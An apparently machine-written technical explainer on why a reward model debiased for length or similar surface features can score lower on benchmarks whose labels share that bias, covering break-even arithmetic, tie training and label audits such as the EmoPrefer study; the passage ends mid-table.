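# Why a debiased preference model can score worse on a benchmark that shares its bias, and how to test for it

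## What a lower score after debiasing can mean

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers usually build one by adding a small layer to a language model, and they use its scores to compare responses and to train other language models. Because a reward model is trained on human judgements, it also picks up their biases. The best known is a preference for long answers, and another is a preference for answers that agree with the user. Debiasing is any method meant to remove such a bias.

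A debiased reward model sometimes scores lower on a benchmark than the original did because it agrees with human choices less often. The debiasing method may have damaged the model. Or the people who labelled the benchmark may have had the same bias as the people who labelled the training data, in which case a model without that bias loses points for good judgments.

### Pairs, scores and accuracy

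A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which is labelled as better. The label need not come from a paid annotator. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an early study of length in reward models, used three datasets with different sources of labels. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. In Stack, upvotes on a technical forum determined the label. In RLCD, the worse response came from a language model that had been given instructions such as to be unhelpful. In all three, the labelled winner is the response marked as better, whether or not it is better.

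To learn from such pairs, a reward model needs a rule that turns two scores into a prediction. Most use the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

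The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$ over the training pairs, so that the model gives labelled winners high probabilities.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt therefore doesn't change the loss. The loss also doesn't account for why a response won, so using any property that helps predict the label will lower it, even if the property is a bad reason to prefer the response.

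*RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test of reward models, counts a pair as correct when the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one by any margin, so random guessing would average 50%. (*RewardBench 2*, from 2025, mostly asks for the one correct response among four, which lowers that baseline to 25%.) A debiasing method can therefore shift every score in the test set without changing accuracy, because accuracy changes only when the two responses in a pair swap order.

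### How a padded answer becomes the labelled winner

The target feature is the surface feature whose influence a debiasing method tries to remove. It is usually length or agreement with the user. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes the general problem as rewarding attributes that predict labels but don't track quality.

In an invented preference pair, the prompt is "Does the Moon rotate?" Response A says in two sentences that it does, about once every 27 days, and that we always see the same side because the Moon orbits the Earth in the same time. Response B has five paragraphs with bold headings. It covers the tides, the phases and the Apollo landings, and halfway down it wrongly states that the Moon does not rotate, because we only ever see one side. An annotator with a long queue skims both, judges B more thorough and labels it the winner.

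Suppose an ordinary reward model gives a true answer, A, a score of 1.0 for its content and a false answer, B, a score of 0.2, then adds 1.5 to B for being long. This addition is a feature bonus, the extra score a judge gives a response for the target feature itself. B now leads 1.7 to 1.0, so the model predicts with 67% probability that B wins, and the benchmark counts the pair as correct. Without the bonus, A leads 1.0 to 0.2. The model then ranks the true answer first, but the benchmark records an error because its label favors B.

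Whether debiasing raises or lowers accuracy depends on which response is labelled as better. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) give an example with similar responses and the opposite result in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. A reward model gave −3.0312 to a long, nicely formatted but partly false explanation of why leaves change colour, and −3.0468 to a short, correct one. Their method reversed this ranking. They expect skilled annotators to reject the partly false answer, and if the label favours the correct one, the reversal raises accuracy.

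A target feature that influenced the labels of both the training set and the test set is a shared confounder. This is a loose use of a statistical term. In statistics, a confounder traditionally meant a variable that precedes the exposure under study and is associated with both the exposure and the outcome, though VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, found no consensus on a formal definition. Confounders are usually pictured as common causes, as when warm weather raises both ice-cream sales and burglaries.

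Some work on reward models uses that causal structure, in which one factor affects both the responses and their labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics, get responses full of jargon, and also like jargon. Their expertise affects both the responses and the labels. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes the same structure, with features that affect both the reasoning a model writes and that reasoning's label.

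Length in the Moon example is not in that position, because it is a property of the response and did not precede it. Shinoda and colleagues therefore treat the internal signals that carry such features as a mediator, a step on the path from the response to its score. The word "confounder" does fit if the two variables are the model's scores and the test labels. A difference in length affects the scores through what the model learned in training, and the labels through the annotators' habit. This common cause makes the scores and labels agree for a reason unrelated to quality. This looser usage is common; *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), for example, calls human preference judgements "systematically confounded by output length".

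A feature can also correlate with the labels without having influenced them. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which a hidden variable, user engagement, raises both content quality and response length, while the preference depends on content alone. Longer responses then win more often, even though the labels are unbiased and length is not a shared confounder. A reward model that measures content imperfectly will still gain accuracy by using length as a proxy for it, so removing length can lower its accuracy on unbiased labels.

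### Why held-out data does not help

Developers normally test a model on data it did not see in training, and the simplest way to get such data is to set aside a random part of the dataset. This guards against memorised answers but not against a shared confounder, because the same annotators labelled both parts, following the same instructions and judging responses from the same models. Whatever made them pick B in the Moon example affects both parts at the same rate, apart from sampling noise. A larger test set only measures agreement with this habit more precisely, and new annotators who share the habit don't help either.

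In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on part of a dataset from the AI company Anthropic and tested them on 5,000 other pairs from it, which shared its length bias. Their method fits a curve to the way scores vary with length, then trains the reward model further so that its scores stop following the curve. For a reward model built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 70.14% to 69.75%, a difference of about 20 pairs that could well be chance. For one built on Gemma2-9B, accuracy rose from 66.42% to 67.34%. Biased test labels therefore do not guarantee a lower score after debiasing. The outcome also depends on how the original model used length and how well it could perform without it.

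### Aligned, conflicting and matched pairs

Overall accuracy combines pairs where a bonus for the target feature helps and pairs where it hurts. Sorting the test pairs by that feature separates the two groups.

| Kind of pair | The labelled winner has | Effect of a feature bonus on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | more of the target feature | raises it |
| Conflicting | less of the target feature | lowers it |
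| Matched | about the same amount | little or none |

The Moon pair is aligned because the label favours the longer response. A careful annotator would have chosen the shorter one, making the pair conflicting. Pairs are sorted by their labels, regardless of which response is better.

Other papers name these groups differently. Shinoda and colleagues call the table's aligned pairs the biased subset and its conflicting pairs the unbiased subset. The name "unbiased" is a little unfortunate, because that subset can contain bad labels like any other. Zhao and colleagues split their test set by whether the chosen or the rejected response was longer.

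RM-Bench, another test of reward models, was built to include all three kinds of pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains that a language model rewrote each response in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every style of the correct response with every style of the incorrect one gives nine combinations. These are split into Easy, where the correct response has the richer style, Normal, where the styles match, and Hard, where the incorrect response has the richer style. An ordinary reward model that Wang and colleagues trained scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, where guessing would score about 50%. The correct answers were the same in all three splits. In an ordinary test set, where the responses haven't been rewritten, aligned and conflicting pairs may differ in more than length.

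### Four explanations of a lower score

Someone who holds a lower score has four explanations to separate.

The score may have fallen because the method removed the bias and the benchmark's labels favour the biased feature. Zhao and colleagues interpret their Qwen result this way. They point out that a model that ranked responses by length alone would get every aligned pair right, which would inflate its overall score because most pairs in their test set were aligned. This argument shows that a drop can be harmless, but not that any particular drop is, because a damaged model may also get aligned pairs wrong.

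A lower score can reflect collateral loss, which means the debiasing method itself made the model worse at judging quality. Wang and colleagues found a clear case with a method that gives each training pair a new weight and retrains the model. The method raised accuracy on the Hard split of RM-Bench by 14.2 points, but performance collapsed on safety prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse. They traced most of the collapse to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this with an ablation, in which they repeated the experiment without the suspected cause. The loss was a side effect of the new weights, not a necessary result of correcting for length or formatting.

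The annotators may also have been right to value the feature. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that a longer answer may be longer because it explains more, and that some users ask for detail. The right length also depends on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of summaries, which should be more concise than creative writing, so no single bonus or penalty for length suits both. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two debiasing methods weakened the link between length and score, but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. If those annotators wanted detail that the prompt called for, debiasing had made the models worse at the task.

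Finally, the method may have over-corrected, going past neutrality so that the judge penalises the feature or ignores it where it matters. Shinoda and colleagues tested an older method that estimates how much of each score is due to length and subtracts it. With this method, one reward model's RM-Bench accuracy fell from 88.43% to 59.64% on the Easy split and rose from 49.82% to 80.07% on the Hard split. A model unaffected by style would score about the same on both, so this one had gone from favouring rich style to penalising it. Its overall accuracy hardly moved, from 71.33% to 71.28%. *One Bias After Another* (2026) requires length to make no difference to the score only when correctness is held fixed, a narrower aim than neutrality towards length everywhere.

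More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the last two overlap whenever a method ignores length on prompts that call for it. An experiment by Singhal and colleagues shows how hard it can be to separate them. They balanced the training data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length difference. On WebGPT, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, and the correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt went from 0.72 to −0.13, so the bias had gone and perhaps slightly reversed. But the model had also learned from fewer pairs, and its accuracy was close to chance, which makes collateral loss hard to rule out. On RLCD, the same balancing lowered accuracy by 6.9 points but reduced the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62. Removing bias can hardly explain that drop, because most of the bias remained. A different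 treatment, which added training pairs whose losing response came from another prompt, cut the correlation on WebGPT to 0.35 and raised accuracy by a point.

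## Working out how large a drop to expect

How much accuracy a judge loses when it stops favouring a feature depends on the share of test pairs that are aligned and on how much its accuracy changes on aligned and on conflicting pairs. A formula combining these gives a rough estimate of how large a drop removing the bias can produce.

### The break-even rule

Leave out the matched pairs, where a feature bonus makes little difference. Let $p$ be the share of aligned pairs among the rest, $a$ the judge's accuracy on them, and $c$ its accuracy on conflicting pairs. Then

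$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,c.$$

If 60 of every 100 pairs are aligned, each point the judge loses on aligned pairs lowers its overall score by 0.6 points, and each point it gains on conflicting pairs raises it by 0.4. To keep the same overall score, the judge must therefore gain 1.5 points on conflicting pairs for every point it loses on aligned ones. In general, if a fraction $p$ of the pairs is aligned, it must gain $p/(1-p)$ points, which is 1 when half the pairs are aligned and 4 when 80% are.

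Results from Shinoda and colleagues illustrate the rule. They subtracted 0.001 from a response's score for each character, then tested two reward models on RewardBench. The first, FsfairX, lost 1.69 points on pairs whose labelled winner was longer (95.14% to 93.45%) and gained 7.19 on pairs whose labelled winner was shorter (77.93% to 85.12%). Changes of that size raise accuracy on any test set with fewer than 81% aligned pairs, and the model's overall accuracy rose from 86.68% to 89.67%. The second model, GRM, lost 1.80 points and gained 1.65, so the penalty raises its accuracy only if fewer than 48% of pairs are aligned. With 60% aligned pairs, the same penalty would have lowered its accuracy by about 0.4 points.

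Published totals don't always fit the formula exactly. Before the penalty, GRM scored 89.94% on the first group and 89.34% on the second. Its overall score was 88.96%, which is lower than both, so it can't be a weighted average of them. The total must include pairs outside both groups or weight the pairs differently. Computing $p$, $a$, $c$ and the overall accuracy from the same list of pairs is safer.

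### When the judge is always right

The first of two invented examples has 100 test pairs. The longer response is better in 50 pairs and the shorter in the other 50, so quality is unrelated to length. Annotators label the first 50 correctly but wrongly pick the longer response in 20% of the others.

| | Longer response labelled the winner | Shorter response labelled the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 50 | 0 |
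| Shorter response is better | 10 | 40 |

So 60 pairs are aligned and 40 conflicting. A perfect judge agrees with the label on 50 of the 60 aligned pairs (83.3%) and all 40 conflicting ones (100%), or 90% overall. Its ten "errors" are all annotator mistakes in aligned pairs.

If a fraction $e$ of the pairs where the shorter response is better are labeled wrongly, then $p = (1+e)/2$ and a perfect judge scores $1 - e/2$, so the ceiling is $1.5 - p$. This assumes that longer responses are better exactly half the time, which may well not be true of real data.

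If a biased judge became perfect, the change in its accuracy would depend on which pairs it had been getting wrong. Suppose the annotators wrongly prefer the longer response in ten of 100 pairs, so a perfect judge scores 90%. A judge that makes the same ten mistakes scores 100%, and would drop ten points on becoming perfect. A second judge also wrongly prefers the longer response in ten pairs, but its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', so only about two of them coincide. It agrees with the annotators on about 84 pairs, and would gain about six points on becoming perfect. A bias shared with the annotators inflates a judge's accuracy only to the extent that it leads the judge to make the same mistakes they do.

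### Why a bonus pays when the judge is unsure

Real reward models are far from perfect at judging content, and a weak judge can gain accuracy by using length even if it can't predict which of its judgments are wrong. In the second invented example, 60% of the pairs are again aligned. For each pair, a single number, $x$, measures the judge's evidence from content in favour of the longer response. It is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of +0.3 when the label favours the longer response or −0.3 when the label favours the shorter one, so the two distributions overlap heavily.

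A judge that picks the longer response whenever $x > 0$ is right 61.8% of the time on both kinds of pair. It ignores the fact that longer responses win more often. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that the longer response is the labelled winner are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + 2(0.3)\,x.$$

The first term is what the judge knows before looking at the content, and the second is what the content adds. To match the labels as often as possible, the judge should pick the longer response when the sum is above zero. That amounts to adding a feature bonus to $x$:

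$$b = \frac{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{2(0.3)} = \frac{0.405}{0.6} = 0.676.$$

Psychologists use the same rule for people telling two faint signals apart. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the best threshold as the log of the prior odds divided by the distance between the two distributions, when both kinds of error are equally bad. The observer should therefore favour the more common answer more strongly when the signals are fainter.

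With the bonus, the judge scores 83.5% on aligned pairs, 35.4% on conflicting pairs and 64.3% overall. Removing the bonus brings all three to 61.8%, a drop of 2.5 points overall. The judge's content sensitivity, meaning how well it separates labelled winners from losers without the bonus, does not change.

A stronger content signal makes the bonus less valuable. In the next table, 60% of the pairs remain aligned and only the mean of the signal changes.

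| Mean of the content signal | Best bonus | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 2.03 | 60.1% | 54.0% | 6.1 points |
| ±0.3 | 0.68 | 64.3% | 61.8% | 2.5 points |
| ±0.5 | 0.41 | 70.5% | 69.1% | 1.4 points |
| ±1.0 | 0.20 | 84.6% | 84.1% | 0.5 points |

A reward model with accuracy near 70%, like the Qwen model that Zhao and colleagues trained, would be close to the third row if the same share of its test pairs were aligned. The size of the drop depends heavily on that share. With a signal of ±0.3 and 70% aligned pairs, the best bonus raises accuracy to 71.0%, and removing it lowers accuracy by 9.2 points.

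In this model, removing a bonus can lower the score by at most $p - 0.5$, or ten points when $p$ is 0.6. A judge with no content signal would lose the full ten points, because it scores 60% by always choosing the longer response and 50% by guessing. A larger drop would need another explanation, such as collateral loss or over-correction. If the judge in the second example turned its bonus of 0.676 into an equal penalty, it would score 54.6%, a drop of 9.6 points, compared with 2.5 points if the bonus were only removed. So even a drop below the limit can be too large for removed bias alone to explain if the judge has a reasonably strong content signal.

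A bonus can also be large enough to lower the judge's accuracy. Above about 1.73 in the second example, the judge loses more correct answers on conflicting pairs than it gains on aligned ones, so removing the bonus raises accuracy even though the labels favour length. Training normally moves the bonus towards the value that suits the training labels, which may be too large for test data with fewer aligned pairs. Reversing the same calculation gives an estimate of the bonus from published accuracies.

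The size of the drop also depends on how strongly the method debiases. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trains a reward model to predict preferences and remove bias at the same time, with a coefficient that sets the weight on removing bias. It reports that a coefficient of 1 greatly reduced the measured bias and gave the best RewardBench accuracy, while a much higher one reduced the bias further but caused a significant drop in accuracy. The paper calls this over-correction and attributes it to a weaker ability to learn real preferences, so the drop is also a case of collateral loss.

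### How preference training learns the feature

The judge in the second example calculated its bonus from known odds, but a trained model learns one by minimising its loss. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows when this happens. It studies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without first building a separate reward model. The DPO loss has the same logistic form as the usual reward-model loss, and in the paper's linear setting, reward-model training is a special case of DPO.

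Their analysis gives each response two groups of features. Causal features determine how good it is, and spurious features, such as length, don't. The model's score is a weighted sum of all of them. For each pair, subtract the loser's features from the winner's. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be the average differences in one causal and one spurious feature, $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ the averages of their squares, and $\Sigma_{cs}$ the average of their product. With one feature of each kind, their solution for the weight that training adds to the spurious feature becomes

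$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2},$$

where $\beta$ is a setting that controls how far DPO lets the model move from its starting point.

The first term in the numerator is mean bias. If winners are longer than losers on average, $\mu_s$ is positive and training rewards length directly. The second term is leakage through correlation with quality. If differences in length correlate with differences in quality, the weight isn't zero even when winners and losers are equally long on average. Because of the minus sign, leakage alone can lead the model to penalise the feature. The two terms could cancel, but only by coincidence.

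Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help because these averages are properties of the data's source. A larger sample makes the estimates of them more precise and brings the model closer to the same non-zero weight. Moya and colleagues split the shortfall of a deployed model into an estimation error, which shrinks as the training set grows, and an error from the change in conditions, which doesn't. In one experiment they trained a small neural network on artificial data and tested it with the spurious correlation reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as they increased the training set from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

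Relying on the feature does no harm if the feature keeps the same relation to the labels, as it does in held-out data from the same source.

The closed-form solution assumes that score differences stay small and that scores are linear in fixed features, neither of which holds exactly for a language model. The paper also assumes that the spurious features do not affect people's preferences, so its labels are free of the shared bias in the Moon example. But the formula uses only the feature differences between winners and losers, so the same differences give the same weight even if they come from biased annotators.

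### Tie training

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data as a remedy. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, for example a short answer and a padded version with the same content. A coin flip decides which response counts as the winner, and the model trains on the pair like any other.

Suppose the model scores the padded version higher by $m$. Averaged over the two possible labels, its loss on the tie is

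$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln\sigma(m) + \ln\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest when $m = 0$. A model that favours padding loses more when the coin goes against it than it gains when the coin goes its way, so training shrinks the gap. The push stops once the two scores are equal. Since both responses have the same content, the tie gives no direct reason to change the weight on content.

How far the weight falls depends on how many ties there are and how much their responses differ in the feature. In the simplest version of the theory, if ties make up a quarter of the data and the feature varies five times as much in them as in ordinary pairs, the weight shrinks to at most 37.5% of its former size.

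Ties don't have to lower accuracy on the original distribution. Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating, among other features, determined which hotel was better. Lobby size, building age and a few other details had no effect on quality but almost always favoured the better hotel in training. When ties made up 30% of the training data, accuracy went from 92.25% to 92.40% on hotels that followed the same pattern. It rose from 74.00% to 82.85% where the irrelevant details didn't predict the better hotel, and from 64.20% to 86.70% where they favoured the worse one.

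### What removing the feature cost in controlled tests

*Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up from October 2026, examines which ties to use when training on all of them is impractical. The simple rule of choosing the ties where the existing model's scores differ most worked well. In a simulation, 100 ties chosen this way improved accuracy about as much as 300 chosen at random.

The paper also measures how much accuracy falls on the original distribution. Its clearest case is a simulation that uses a linear model, not a language model, with ten core features and ten spurious ones. The model was trained on 1,000 comparisons and up to 500 ties, and the results were averaged over five runs. With all 500 ties, accuracy on the training distribution fell from 86.0% to 84.2%, while accuracy on data where the spurious features were uninformative rose from 71.0% to 81.1%. Someone who saw only the accuracy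 on the training distribution would conclude that the model had become slightly worse.

The size of the drop varied across the other experiments. A small neural network's score on similar data fell from 83.7% to 82.8%. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was also fine-tuned on two tasks. One was a new version of the hotel task. In the other, the model had to prefer a safe response to an unsafe one, and blue diamond emojis had been inserted into both, usually more into the safe one.

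| Model and task | Training distribution | Feature uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated linear model | 86.0% → 84.2% | 71.0% → 81.1% |
| Llama, hotels | 97.8% → 97.9% | 73.4% → 95.8% |
| Llama, emojis | 96.1% → 92.6% | 71.1% → 84.0% |

The contrast between the Llama tasks fits the second invented example. The hotel pairs differed clearly in quality, and the trained model judged them well without the irrelevant details, so it had little accuracy to lose. Safety was harder for it to judge. The safe response had more diamonds in 97.5% of pairs on average, so always picking the response with more diamonds would have scored higher than either version of the model.

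Even the 3.5-point drop on the emoji task would have been larger if tie training had fully removed the bias. The test sets contained the same responses and differed only in which one received more diamonds, so a model that ignored diamonds would score the same on all of them. After tie training, Llama scored 92.6% when the diamonds usually favoured the safe response, 84.0% when they were uninformative and 75.5% when they usually favoured the unsafe one, so it was still using the diamonds.

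The absence of a drop also doesn't prove that a method removed the bias. Continuing to train the original emoji model with ties added, instead of starting afresh, left accuracy on the training distribution at 96.4% and raised accuracy with uninformative diamonds from 71.1% to 81.7%. But the model had become slightly more sensitive to diamonds, as measured by how strongly its preference changed when they were deleted from a response.

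### The same drop from different causes

In all the *Selective Tie Learning* experiments, the labels depended on real quality or safety and never on the spurious feature. The linear model lost 1.8 points because it stopped using a useful proxy for quality.

The second invented example could describe that situation or its opposite. Annotators may have picked the longer response in 60% of the pairs because length impressed them, or the longer response may really have been better in 60% of the pairs and they labelled every pair correctly. If the content signal relates to the labels in the same way, then in both cases the best bonus is 0.676 and removing it lowers the score by 2.5 points. In the second case, those points are correct judgements that the model no longer makes. The size of a drop can show whether removed bias is a plausible explanation, but not why the longer responses won.

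## Checking whether the test labels favour the feature

An audit of the labels needs only the test pairs, so it can come before anyone scores a judge on them. The auditor finds out who or what picked the labelled winners, then measures how well surface features alone predict those picks.

### Where the labels came from

Test labels that come from the same annotators or instructions as the training labels probably share their biases. Public votes carry a similar risk, because long answers can impress voters as easily as they impress paid annotators. Labels based on a check, such as whether a maths result matches a known solution or a program passes its tests, leave less room for this bias because style doesn't affect the check. Length can still predict those labels, for instance if a model's wrong answers tend to be longer.

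When a reward model picks the winners, its preferences affect the labels. *PIKA* (2025) describes a dataset in which a reward model chose among five candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The model picked the longest response for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected if its choice were unrelated to length. The paper concludes that length did not dominate the choice, which seems fair. But a judge trained on such labels and tested on more of them would share the reward model's preference for longer responses, even if it is mild.

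Unanimous labels are not necessarily safer. EmoPrefer is a benchmark in which people watch a video clip and choose the more accurate of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. In its first version, three annotators agreed on the winner of each of 574 pairs. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier given only the lengths of the descriptions scored 79.7 on these pairs, where guessing would score about 50. It scored 56.1 on the second version, where a single annotator labelled each pair. Only two AI models wrote the descriptions in the first version, and a classifier given only the model behind each description also scored 79.7. Length was probably just a way of telling the two models apart, and the annotators mostly preferred one of them.

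### Always picking the longer response

The simplest rule that ignores content is to pick the longer response every time. Excluding pairs of equal length, its agreement with the labels is the share of aligned pairs, which is $p$ in the break-even rule. Subtracting 0.5 from this share gives the most that removing a length bonus could lower the score in the second invented example.

Singhal and colleagues (2023) reported this rate for their three datasets. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported it for a test set from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. A recent figure can be derived from *JudgmentBench* (2026), in which people compared outputs generated at different intended levels of quality for 30 tasks. The output of higher intended quality was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and people preferred it 66.9% of the time.

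| Dataset | Source of the labels | Agreement with the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | human comparisons | 55.7% |
| Stack | upvotes | 59.6% |
| RLCD | instructions given to the model that wrote the responses | 63.1% |
| OpenAssistant | human rankings | 66% |
| JudgmentBench | human comparisons | about 67% |

The tasks differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but we can use them to check the drops in Singhal and colleagues' balancing experiment. If 55.7% of the WebGPT test pairs were aligned, as in the full dataset, removing a length bonus can account for at most 5.7 of the 8.9 points lost there. A drop within the limit proves little, though, since RLCD lost 6.9 points, well within its limit of 13.1, even though most of the length bias remained.

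A judge can learn to favour longer responses even from labels with a rate near 50%. WebGPT has the lowest rate in the table, yet its reward model had the strongest correlation between length and score of the three that Singhal and colleagues trained. They tracked the model's confidence on each training pair over several rounds of training, and its predictions stayed uncertain for most pairs. Among the pairs it came to predict confidently, the longer response had usually won those it got right, and the shorter response had won nearly all those it got wrong. This fits the second invented example, in which even a small imbalance produces a large length bonus because the content signal is weak.

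Average lengths are a poor substitute for the agreement rate. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses were slightly longer on average than rejected ones in its data, but that length alone was a poor way to tell them apart. A few very long chosen responses can produce such a difference, so $p$ can't be calculated from it.

### Adding other surface features

Length is seldom the only surface feature that predicts the labels. A content-blind probe is a small classifier that predicts the labelled winner from such features alone. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used an early form of it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to predict which of two summaries people preferred. Its only inputs were the model that wrote each summary and the log ratio of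 the two lengths. They then set the log ratio to zero to compare models at equal length. An auditor can fit the same regression and check how often it predicts the label correctly.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) has a useful list of features to include. It studies votes on Compar:IA, a French site where users compare answers from AI models. It counts headings, list items, bold text, code blocks and emoji, and measures length, readability and variety of vocabulary. Agreement with the user is harder to include, because it depends on what the user believes.

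The probe should also include which model wrote each response, if the benchmark records it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined people's ratings of AI responses. The model and the response's position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding five surface features raised this to 23.1%. Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points for lists and headings. The association with length was stronger for long prompts and controversial topics, so a single rate for a whole benchmark may hide large differences between kinds of prompt.

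In RewardBench 2, even the direction differs between subsets. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read examples and propose surface patterns as short true-or-false tests in code, such as a test for more than 300 words. They kept a pattern only if its association with chosen or rejected responses was statistically significant in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of the stated label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent, so 1 would mean no association.

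| Subset | Pattern in the response | Associated label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | more than 300 words | rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | more than three bullet points | rejected | 6.11 |
| Safety | apologetic words | chosen | 25.5 |
| Factuality | section headings | chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | much longer than the prompt | rejected | 2.0 |

Ravuru and Srivastava see the Ties result as a rediscovery of the known link between length and reward, but in Ties, as in Focus, the rejected responses are the longer ones. Removing a judge's length bonus should therefore raise its accuracy in Focus, and a drop there would need another explanation. In the overall score, a gain in Focus could cancel a loss elsewhere.

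### The EmoPrefer audit

Yang and colleagues did most of their audit on the second version of EmoPrefer, which has 2,096 pairs of descriptions written by seven AI models. The two descriptions in a pair always come from different models. Yang and colleagues dropped 471 pairs that annotators had called equal, which left 1,625. They measured performance with weighted F1, which balances wrong picks against missed ones for each of the two possible answers, then averages the results, weighted by how common each answer is. On these data, it can be interpreted much like accuracy.

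Their probe was a logistic regression on the lengths of the two descriptions, the difference and log ratio of those lengths, and the identities of the two models. They compared it with two judges they had fine-tuned on the same labels. One took only the descriptions as input, and the other also took video frames and sound.

| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 552 pairs that contradict win rates |
|---|---|---|
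| Length only | 56.1 | 18.8 |
| Model identity only | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| Length and identity | 65.8 | 9.8 |
| Text judge | 66.5 | 20.4 |
| Audio-visual judge | 66.8 | 27.5 |

On all pairs, the full probe scored within a point of the audio-visual judge, and the probe's 95% confidence interval, 63.2 to 68.2, includes both judges' scores. The text judge's result is also a warning, because it did about as well as the audio-visual judge without access to the clip. The writers' identities remained about as useful after controlling for length. On 310 pairs of similar length, the probe scored 64.4, the text judge 65.6 and the audio-visual judge 65.3.

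The probe took the models' identities from the benchmark's records, which the judges did not have, but the judges could infer identity from style. A simple classifier based on word frequencies identified the right model for 99.5% of the descriptions, compared with 14.3% for guessing among the seven models. Identity helped predict the labels because the models' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. Always picking the description from the model with the higher win rate, as estimated on separate training pairs, matched 66% of the labels. Length doesn't explain these win rates, since the wordiest model won only 63% of the time.

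Two further tests confirmed that the probes depended on identity. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the identities, the identity-only probe's score fell to 47.3. Swapping the two identities in each test pair reversed 45% of the full probe's decisions, while swapping the lengths reversed 32%.

In the remaining 552 pairs (34%), the annotator preferred the description from the model with the lower win rate. If win rate is the target feature, these are the conflicting pairs, and a judge that always chose the model with the higher win rate would get all of them wrong. The trained judges chose that model on 63% to 80% of these pairs, and a version of the audio-visual model trained without any EmoPrefer labels did so on 64%. A judge trained on other data can therefore still share the annotators' preference.

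### Debiasing the judge with separate heads

Yang and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut with a method adapted from ODIN. A head is a final layer that turns a model's internal representation of a response into a score. In ODIN, a reward model has two heads on the same representation, one for quality, $r_Q$, and one for length, $r_L$. Training applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss to their sum, so the two heads together have to predict the labels. Two more terms in the loss divide the work between them:

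$$\big|\rho(r_Q, L)\big| - \rho(r_L, L) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of training examples. The first term is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. The second term is zero when the weights of the two heads, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, are orthogonal, meaning that the heads use separate directions in the representation. A quality head whose weights were all zero would trivially have no correlation with length, so ODIN normalises the weights to prevent this.

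After training, the developer discards the length head and uses $r_Q$ alone, hoping that the length head has captured length's effect on the labels and the quality head has learned the rest. On OpenAssistant, Chen and colleagues reduced the correlation between score and length to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell on aligned pairs and rose on conflicting ones.

The EmoPrefer version has three heads, for content, length and the writer's win rate. Training discourages the content head from correlating with length or win rate, and only the content head judges the test pairs. Yang and colleagues compared this version with controls trained without the decorrelation. The last column below is an estimate for the other 1,073 pairs, calculated by treating weighted F1 as if it were accuracy.

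| Judge | All pairs | 552 contradicting pairs | Other pairs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
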